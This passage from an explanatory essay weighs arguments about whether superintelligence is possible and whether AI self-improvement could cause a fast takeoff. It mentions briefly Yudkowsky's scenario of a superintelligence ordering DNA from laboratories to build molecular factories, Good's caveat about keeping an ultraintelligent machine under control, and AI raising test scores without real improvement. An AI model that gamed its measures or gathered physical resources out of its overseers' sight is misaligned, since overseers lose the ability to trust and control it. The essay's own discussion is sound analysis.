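Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that human-level AI is impossible even though the mind is entirely physical. Computers run algorithms, which carry out mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a living body in a changing natural and social environment. This is a complex system, and mathematicians can model such systems only partially. They conclude that nobody will ever have a model of human intelligence good enough to turn into a program.

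Their central idea is that human life is "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 50p.

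Machine learning has a similar weakness, because its usual guarantees assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as the training data. If society keeps changing, good results in training don't guarantee good performance later. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. People also learn from a limited past and then act in a changing world, often without an adequate model of it. To show that machines can't do this, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify what lets people cope and explain why no machine could have it.

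They do answer Chalmers's suggestion that engineers could copy a brain. They argue that an exact simulation would require the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody can measure, and that even then it would reproduce only one possible course of events. But engineers only need a working brain, which doesn't have to behave exactly like the original. A copy with slightly different starting conditions might make different everyday choices and still be able to design a bridge. Real brains keep working despite small changes in temperature, the loss of some cells and the effects of caffeine, which suggests that much of the fine detail doesn't matter, though nobody yet knows how much of it does.

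Landgrebe and Smith also distrust AI's test scores, partly because test questions and answers leak into the training data. Leaks can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since no earlier proof existed. But mathematics has explicit rules, so it isn't the kind of activity they consider impossible to model. They do consider conversation impossible to model, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who held five-minute text chats with a person and a program picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. On a strict reading of Landgrebe and Smith's argument, it should have done much worse, but five minutes of small talk is very different from two years of negotiating a peace treaty.

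### Whether intelligence can be general

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that general intelligence doesn't exist. He wrote that humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that much of what people call intelligence comes from their culture, since children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. He concluded that improving a brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't raise output if everything else stays the same.

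He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that, averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than chance. For example, three coin flips can come out in eight ways. Each result of the first two flips is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another, so any rule for predicting the third flip is right in exactly half of the eight cases. If all eight sequences are equally likely, the first two flips give no information about the third.

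Yudkowsky responds in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that some sequences are more likely than others in the actual world. The reply was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. His example is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives about two-thirds. The rule can learn any coin's bias, so it is more general than a rule that always gives the same answer. A person is more general still, and can notice that a sequence keeps repeating "heads, tails, tails", which Laplace's rule would miss. Generality therefore comes in degrees. A superintelligence would only have to beat people at the kinds of problem that the actual world contains, not at every logically possible problem.

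Yudkowsky makes a similar point about bodies. People evolved on land but have learned to fly aircraft and walk on the Moon, while octopuses have done neither. A human brain might struggle to control eight arms directly, but a person could probably learn to operate an eight-armed robot from a console.

Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve every major problem. Yudkowsky replied that even the most gifted people have ordinary human brains, so their limits are weak evidence about the limits of a machine that differs from people much more than people differ from one another. For the same reason, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket was no evidence that humans would fail.

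Chollet's best point is that individuals achieve so much because they inherit knowledge and tools from a whole civilisation. No one person could build a modern computer from scratch. But an AI system can also use what civilisation has stored, and sometimes it doesn't need to. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Go has fixed rules and gives a clear result after every game, so this doesn't show that a machine could work out medicine the same way. Medical research would also need patients, laboratories and time. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but adds that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would still speed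 up science.

A related view is that intelligence is a collection of separate tricks for particular tasks, with no common principle to improve. This resembles Hanson's reason for doubting that one project could outpace all others. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that a machine with all of our tricks would still be dangerous. It could also run them faster and add new ones. If there is no common principle, engineers may have to improve each ability separately, which would make progress more uneven but would not stop it.

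Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, revived the dispute in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that he said human intelligence only seems general to us, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". Their disagreement has little bearing on what machines could do. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"* describes a paper in which he and his co-authors propose that term in place of "artificial general intelligence". LeCun expects superhuman machines, so he is not arguing that superintelligence is impossible. Chollet doesn't reject human-level AI either, and in 2025 he co-founded the company Ndea to pursue it.

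### Whether there is a ceiling near the human level

Intelligence must have some upper limit, since any machine has finite energy and no signal can travel faster than light. But a limit rules out superintelligence only if it is close to human ability. The speed of light also limits how fast vehicles can travel, for example, but aeroplanes are still much faster than runners.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, suggested in 2015 that the limit might be close. Brundage quotes him as saying that AI research could face "a kind of wall" because of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. This could explain why whales and elephants, whose brains are larger than ours, are not superintelligent. If so, computers might become as clever as people, with quicker access to knowledge, but no cleverer.

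Exponential growth makes long plans hard to search, even with much faster computers. If every step of a plan offers ten options, a plan of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible versions. A computer that is a million times faster can search only six steps further ahead in the same time. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) gives the extreme example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal general intelligence, which would require an astronomical amount of computation.

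But a superintelligence doesn't have to be ideal, and good judgement reduces the amount of searching it has to do. Chess and Go also have exponentially many possible continuations, and programs now play both far better than any person because they have learned which moves are worth considering. If those games have a wall, it is not near the human level. The comparison with whales is also weak, because brains differ in structure as well as size. Bengio described the wall as a guess, and he has since become one of the most prominent people to warn about superintelligence. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. His change of view doesn't disprove the hypothesis, but critics can no longer cite him as expecting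 AI to stop near the human level.

The physicist David Deutsch gives a different reason to expect a ceiling. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone could understand. He compares this with how an old laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. By the same reasoning, a machine might think faster than a person or remember more, but it could not have ideas that people could never understand. Deutsch accepts that human-level AI is possible, and he expects people to be able to add speed and memory to their own minds.

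If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is impossible, but the speed and collective forms are still possible and could leave people far behind. A person reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours each working day would need about 23 years to read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. Someone who needed centuries to understand an idea could not use it. Deutsch's comparison is also uncertain. Mathematicians can prove that a computer is universal because they have an exact definition of computation, but nobody has an equally exact definition of explanation. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may become a test of his view. Mathematicians have learned little from it so far, but Deutsch would expect them to understand it eventually.

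Chaotic systems set a firmer limit, which no amount of intelligence could overcome, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. A forecast for a particular day next year would require measurements more than 10<sup>54</sup> times as accurate.

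The same may be true of elections, wars and financial markets, so it is reasonable to doubt stories in which a superintelligence carries out a flawless secret plan over ten years. But acting well often requires much less foresight. A pilot who can correct the aircraft's course quickly doesn't need to predict every gust of wind. Human forecasters had not reached the limit even for weather. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast outperformed the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested, for forecasts up to ten days ahead.

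### Whether present methods can get there

LeCun mainly criticizes large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Fortune (2026) reported his view that developers will never reach human-level intelligence by training such models, or by using text alone. He thinks that planning requires predicting the consequences of one's actions, and that machines must learn to make such predictions from the physical world. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn models of the world from the senses, have consistent memory and can plan. His new company is trying to build such world models from video.

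The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a related criticism for longer. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that larger neural networks would not reason reliably and that engineers should combine them with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. In a September 2025 New York Times essay, he still argued that making language models larger would not produce human-level AI.

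The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that systems built on language models can reason their way to new results, but they are weaker evidence against what Marcus and LeCun actually claim. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis relied on Lean, a symbolic system of the kind Marcus wants developers to use. Today's leading models also learn from images, and from trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so LeCun's remark about text alone no longer describes them well. A fairer test of his view would be physical work, such as learning to manage an unfamiliar kitchen as quickly as a teenager can. If LeCun and Marcus are right, human-level AI will need further inventions and may arrive later, but neither claims that those inventions are impossible.

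Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, make a much stronger claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they have proved that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computing time grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. For instance, if each additional bit of input doubled the time, going from 50 bits to 100 would multiply it by about a million billion.

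In their proof, a learner receives examples of situations and what people did in them. It has to find a program, below a set length, that gives a human-like response slightly more often than random choice would. If a situation allows 1,000 responses and ten of them are human-like, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. The task is deliberately easy, so a proof that it is intractable would be impressive.

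The proof compares learning human behaviour with a problem that computer scientists know to be hard. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which. Anyone with a fast machine for learning human behaviour could supposedly give it these labelled strings instead. If the machine found a program that predicted the labels well, the first case would be true, and if it failed, the second would be. A fast learning machine would therefore solve the hard problem quickly, which theorists believe is impossible.

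Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the mistake in the proof. The proof requires a machine that can learn from any data a computer can generate quickly, including data scrambled by an encryption program. A machine that can learn from human behaviour might fail on such data, because human behaviour is much more orderly. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Since nothing in the mathematics refers specifically to people, the same reasoning would prove that computers can't do things they already do, such as sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, or tell bright pictures from dark ones.

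A 2024 report in Neerlandistiek, a Dutch language-studies journal, on a talk by van Rooij describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such assumptions make learning practical. Image-recognition networks, for example, succeed partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like intelligence is learnable. He thinks repairing the proof would require defining human-like behaviour exactly and showing that some important part of it is unlearnable. It would not be enough to point out that no machine can predict the messages of someone using a secret, unbreakable code, because nobody needs AI to do that.

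Even if repaired, the proof would apply only to human-like intelligence learned from examples of human behaviour. It would not rule out copying a brain, or building a machine that surpasses people without resembling them, as chess programs do at chess. Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that AI systems built in the near future can be "at best decoys" of human thinking. That may be a fair warning to psychologists who treat language models as models of the mind, but a mathematical proof written by an AI system is correct or incorrect regardless of what kind of system wrote it.

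The objections compare as follows:

| Objection | What it would rule out | Best reply | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas and Penrose) | A machine that matches the mind in every respect | People can't show that their own reasoning is consistent | Leading logicians reject it |
| Chinese room | Understanding that comes from a program alone | Machines could outperform people without understanding | Unresolved, but leaves performance open |
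| Nobody can model a complex system such as the mind | Human-level AI | People also cope with a changing world without a full model of it | Unproven; long, open-ended work is the best test |
| No intelligence is general | Superiority on all possible problems | Only the actual world's problems matter | True of all possible problems, but no barrier |
| Wall of complexity | Ability far above the human level | Programs far surpass people at chess and Go | False in some fields, open in others |
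| People are universal explainers | Quality superintelligence | Speed and numbers could still leave people far behind | Unproven |
| Chaos limits prediction | Detailed long-range forecasts of some systems | Acting well often needs less foresight | Sound, but narrow |
| Language models are not enough | Human-level AI by current methods alone | Developers can add other methods, and already do | Open, though weaker since the mathematical results of 2026 |
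| Learning human-like intelligence is intractable | Human-like AI learned from human data | The proof covers arbitrary data, not human data | Not established |

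## The case for a fast takeoff

Even if superintelligence is possible, it could take decades to follow human-level AI. The main reason to expect it sooner is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. An AI researcher could become more capable with each success, whereas human researchers stay about as clever as they were. The speed of this process depends on how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each takes.

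### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He wrote that the first such "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

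Good's argument leaves open how much better each new design would be and how soon it would arrive. The first ultraintelligent machine might work for thirty years and produce a successor that is 1 per cent more capable. In expecting an explosion, he assumed both Chalmers's proportionality thesis and a short wait between generations.

Good's argument also doesn't settle the speed of takeoff, because it starts with a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity and so already meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Later writers start the process earlier. An AI system can speed up AI research if it is good at that research, even if it can't beat people at law, medicine or poetry.

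The argument also doesn't depend on computer chips improving at their historical rate. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) think there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow human-level AI through an intelligence explosion. They say they don't assume that Moore's law (the long-running trend for the number of components on a chip to double about every two years) will continue, or that faster computers automatically mean faster thought.

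### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the gap in Good's argument into a question that evidence could answer. An AI system can use its intelligence to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent. Yudkowsky calls this gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asks whether an AI system could keep getting such returns or they would soon stop.

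He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, though he stresses that he is not arguing that AI must behave like uranium. Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until his team shut it down after 28 minutes.

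The doubling took two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the slower decay of leftover fragments. Without these, k would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster. The speed of AI self-improvement also depends on the delay between rounds. A system that improves by rewriting its own software can start the next round almost at once, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years, even if both gain the same amount from each round.

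Yudkowsky describes what would happen at three levels of return. If returns are low, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose the benefit of extra thinking grows only with its logarithm, as it does for many search problems in computer science. In base 10, a million units of work then bring a gain of 6. Adding those 6 units to the original million and starting again brings a gain of 6.0000026, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy.

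If returns are slightly above the break-even point, the speed-up is gradual. Yudkowsky associates this view with Robin Hanson. The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades without exploding. On this view, AI systems that do research would join that process, and no single system would contribute more than a small part of the total. Growth could still become extremely fast by present standards, and Hanson forecast that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

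Yudkowsky defends the third possibility, an explosion. He argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection therefore kept producing substantial gains without needing exponentially more time, even though it did not become any cleverer. A process that did become cleverer should produce gains at an increasing rate. He also argues that people have never been able to use the productivity gains from farming, science and computers to speed up their own neurons. An AI system could make the equivalent change to itself, so human economic growth may be a poor guide to how fast it would improve.

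The argument about brains identifies a real difference between people and machines, but it doesn't show how large the returns would be. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also assumes that improvements that were easy for evolution to find would be easy for engineers. Evolution could enlarge skulls slightly over thousands of generations, and the changes that helped survival would spread. AI researchers may face quite different problems, and may already have used the easiest solutions.

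### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover

Bostrom's 2014 book expresses the same question as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast, but if both double, the speed doesn't change.

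At first, people supply nearly all the optimization power. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than people do. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its AI does as much research as another 100. If the AI becomes twice as productive, total effort rises from 1,100 to 1,200, or only 9 per cent. Some years later, the AI does the work of 10,000 researchers. Doubling its productivity now raises total effort from 11,000 to 21,000, or 91 per cent. Past the crossover, nearly every improvement in the system speeds up the next one.

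The system's growth then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system grows exponentially, because its rate of improvement rises in proportion to its ability. If recalcitrance rises as fast as ability does, the system gains a fixed amount each month. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. The software could come last, when the world already has enough computers to run many copies of it or run it very fast, which he calls a hardware overhang. A system that has just learned to read well could also absorb the contents of the internet quickly. And if human-level AI is late because researchers lack one crucial insight, finding that insight might take a system from well below human level to well above it.

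Events have weakened some of these reasons. Language models were trained on much of the internet years before they could do a researcher's job, so the gain from that material will not come all at once near the human level. Developers also already use very large numbers of chips to train and run these models. A milder hardware overhang is still possible, because training a leading model takes much more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just finished training a human-level system could therefore use the same chips to run many thousands of copies.

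The ratio cannot predict a takeoff because intelligence has no agreed unit and recalcitrance is whatever value makes the two sides of the equation equal. More recent work replaces both with quantities that researchers can at least try to measure.

### AI that does AI research

The modern argument for a fast takeoff starts from ordinary work inside AI companies. Researchers think of a way to improve a model, write the code, run an experiment, study the results and decide what to try next. If AI can do all of these steps, a company can do more research by running more copies of its AI instead of hiring and training more people.

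Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's own work has moved in this direction. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote the code for the first Claude models themselves. Early chatbots then supplied short pieces of code for people to copy, and from 2025 coding agents could write and edit whole files. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, expects AI to take over the rest of the process. In *Import AI 455* (2026), he points out that the length of tasks models can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a person, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. However, a research project can last for months, and a model that fails half the time needs someone to notice its failures.

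In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call AI that can fully automate AI research and development "ASARA". They argue that ASARA might not need better computer chips to cause an intelligence explosion, because better software can make existing chips do far more. This is their reply to sceptics, who often ask how such systems could get better chips quickly enough.

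### When progress speeds up

Let A stand for software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power can do. If a new method lets a model reach the same test score with half the computation, A has doubled. Let R stand for research effort. The model says that the percentage growth of A over a short period, g, is proportional to

g = A<sup>−β</sup> × R<sup>λ</sup>

The number β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves a fixed research team's rate of progress. The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the team doubles its speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the team makes it only about 41 per cent faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for results.

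As long as people do the research, research effort (R) doesn't depend on software efficiency (A), and a company can keep progress steady only by increasing its effort as research gets harder. For the growth rate g to stay constant, R<sup>λ</sup> must grow as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, so each doubling of research effort produces λ/β doublings of software efficiency. This ratio is r, the returns to research. The usual definition of r uses cumulative research effort, but under steady growth this doubles as often as current effort, so the ratio is the same.

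Once AI does the research, R is no longer independent. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the formula gives

g = A<sup>−β</sup> × A<sup>λ</sup> = A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is above 1, growth speeds up as A rises. If r is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

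Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling after full automation takes three months. If r is 1.4, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.32, so the next doubling takes 0.76 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling cuts the growth rate by about a fifth, so the next takes 1.23 times as long.

| Doublings of software efficiency | Total gain | Time taken if r = 1.4 | Time taken if r = 1 | Time taken if r = 0.7 |
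|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 4-fold | 5.3 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 9.3 months | 15 months | 2 years |
| 10 | About 1,000-fold | 11.6 months | 2.5 years | 7.6 years |
| 20 | About 1,000,000-fold | 12.3 months | 5 years | 68 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. After two doublings, the fastest and slowest are only about six weeks apart. By the twentieth, the fastest has taken about a year and the slowest about a human lifetime. Someone watching the start would therefore learn little about how the process will end, unless they could measure r directly.

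With r at 1.4, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into about 12.4 months. This is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate before then. It leaves out physical limits, such as the minimum amount of computation that each task requires. It also leaves out the fixed supply of chips in the short run. AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking, and a million of them sharing one set of chips may spend most of their time waiting to use it.

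The speed of an explosion doesn't depend on r alone. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is again 1.4, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last and the series takes about 23 months to finish. Even if r is below 1, full automation could produce a large burst of progress that later dies away. If software efficiency had been doubling once a year before automation and r were 0.7, the first seven doublings would still each take less than a year, and software would become 128 times as efficient in about three and a half years instead of seven.

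### How far software alone could go

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published the most detailed attempts to apply this kind of model. Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback from better software could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, meaning r is above 1 in the model. But Ramez Naam, a technology writer, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

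Training time is an obvious obstacle to a software explosion, because a series of ever-shorter doublings seems impossible if each new model takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. If a new method needs a quarter of the computation, a twelve-week training run takes three weeks on the same chips. This is a good answer if companies are willing to use the gain to shorten training. Until now they have mostly used better methods to train larger and more capable models, so they would have to choose between making each model as good as possible and starting the next one sooner.

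Davidson and Houlden (2025) then asked how far such an explosion would go, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their model needs an estimate of how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research. It also needs r, a figure for how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel, and the distance between current software and the best possible software. Nobody knows any of these precisely, so they gave each a range of plausible values and ran the model many times with different combinations.

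Davidson and Houlden put the chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance that it would fit in more than ten years' progress at about 20 per cent. A "year of progress" here means AI's recent annual gain from better software and more computing power combined. The explosion would have to match that gain through software alone, and any new chips would add to the total.

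These odds concern the pace of progress, so they don't directly give the chance of a takeoff within a year. Three years of progress might or might not be enough to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Recent history suggests the change would at least be large, since language models went from unreliable arithmetic to open problems in mathematics in the three years to 2026. Davidson and Houlden's figures also leave about a 40 per cent chance that the explosion would bring less than three years' progress in one year.

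To illustrate a larger intelligence explosion, Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold gain in efficiency could mean. Before the explosion, a company might run 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. Afterwards, it might run 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. Each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. This outcome would include all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, because the AI researchers would be faster, more numerous and better at thinking.

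The weakest part of Davidson and Houlden's calculation is the estimate of how far software is from its limits. One of them asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain software could become, then had others review the answers. A reader objected that the true uncertainty was much greater than the model allowed, and that a wider range would make both a dramatic explosion and an early end more likely. The researcher replied that this was fair and that the estimates of the limits were "especially speculative". Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

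### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

The growth model starts when AI can already do AI research, so a fast takeoff may be far off if reaching that point takes decades. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains why he changed his mind over three months. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

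Patel's main evidence is the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that AI has mostly learned to prove things and has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a proof that teaches them nothing disappoints them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can use one that works even if nobody understands why. Answering thousands of small, well-defined questions might therefore be extremely valuable for AI, even if it would do little for mathematics.

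Patel also thinks that many undiscovered improvements are combinations of existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its central component, attention, was already known as a way to connect distant parts of a text and to divide training among many processors. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI system that can draw on the whole literature and keep trying combinations might find such improvements sooner. But the right combination is easy to see in hindsight, and nobody knows how many plausible ones researchers in 2015 would have had to test to find it.

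Patel expects progress to accelerate very rapidly once AI matches the best researchers. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes his estimate that each automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and without breaks, would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person does. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, though matching the best expert in each field is closer to a demanding version of human-level AI. Thousands of fast copies of such an AI would probably meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence soon afterwards.

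Cindy Wu made the strongest criticism of the comparison in a reply to Patel on X. She argued that turning a vague goal such as "general intelligence" into something measurable is most of the work. A mathematician can give a computer an exact statement to prove, but an AI researcher has to choose a measure. If the measure is poor, the system may score well without becoming more useful, just as a school can raise its exam results by teaching pupils only how to pass the exam.

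In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, which developers have used for years to compare methods. Other measures, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, would not depend on any particular way of building AI. He adds that successful methods tend to spread beyond the task they were invented for. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the models later became useful in many other fields.

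Wu also argued that progress depends on data, which people have to create. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from better ways to filter it and generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do this work, and an AI system that can do their other work could probably do this too. The finding covers only public datasets and the first stage of training. Teaching a model to do a job such as managing a hospital ward may still need data from people who know the job.

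Patel's argument is therefore more convincing about the automation of AI research than about what follows. He says that GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't edit his videos. He expects better learning algorithms to close such gaps, because a system that learns as well as a person could learn to edit videos. If automated researchers can find and test those algorithms, progress in one narrow field could spread quickly to the rest. But if the right test for them is hard to define, AI could become very good at raising its scores while improving much more slowly at everything else.

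Other forecasters expect a short gap between automated research and broad ability. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in November 2026 after new evidence on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that all the update's contributors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work existing before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. If both arrive in 2027, the second could follow the first within months. Mowshowitz himself considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less likely than not, though he thinks superintelligence that year is a real possibility.

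### Chips and factories

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production. An intelligence explosion could run on software alone, on software and chip design, or on all three. One that depended more on physical production would start more slowly but could go further.

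A software explosion could be the fastest, because a new algorithm can reach every computer in a company within hours. It could happen on the chips in existing data centres, so people outside the company might see little sign of it at first. It would end when the software was close to the best those chips could run.

Better chip designs would raise that limit, but factories take around three months to make an advanced chip from a finished design, so a new design can't double the world's computing power in a week. Suppose the world has a million AI chips and makes another million each year, so that total computing power doubles in a year. If an AI system designed a chip twice as powerful in a single afternoon, factories would still turn out the old design for three months while the first new chips went through production. Total computing power would then double in about seven and a half months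 instead of twelve.

Expanding production is slower still. A new chip factory usually takes years to build and needs specialised machines from other factories. If each doubling of capacity took two years, ten doublings would take twenty years. AI could shorten this by planning construction better and by controlling robots that work day and night, including on building more robots. Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in a month to a year comes from a model of this general kind, in which computers can do all skilled work and the economy can keep building more of them. The model doesn't require any machine to be cleverer than a person. An explosion through production could therefore start slowly and later bring faster economic growth than the world has ever had.

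Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that a superintelligence might avoid these delays. In his scenario, an AI system first uses up the improvements available through software and existing computers, and by then it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the results to build molecular factories, which make faster computers. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the structure of many proteins with high accuracy, but no molecular factory followed. AlphaFold was a specialised tool that couldn't design such a factory, so its record doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail. But predicting a protein's shape was evidently only a small part of the problem, and the remaining parts might need years of laboratory experiments.

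Even people who expect superintelligence soon see experiments as a remaining difficulty. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that a lack of intelligence is no longer what stops AI from greatly surpassing people in every field. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that Wang thinks AI still lacks specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. He offered this as a reason for optimism about AI's progress. But if he is right, a software explosion would mainly add intelligence, which is no longer scarce, and fields such as medicine would still have to wait for trial results.

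## The case for a slow takeoff

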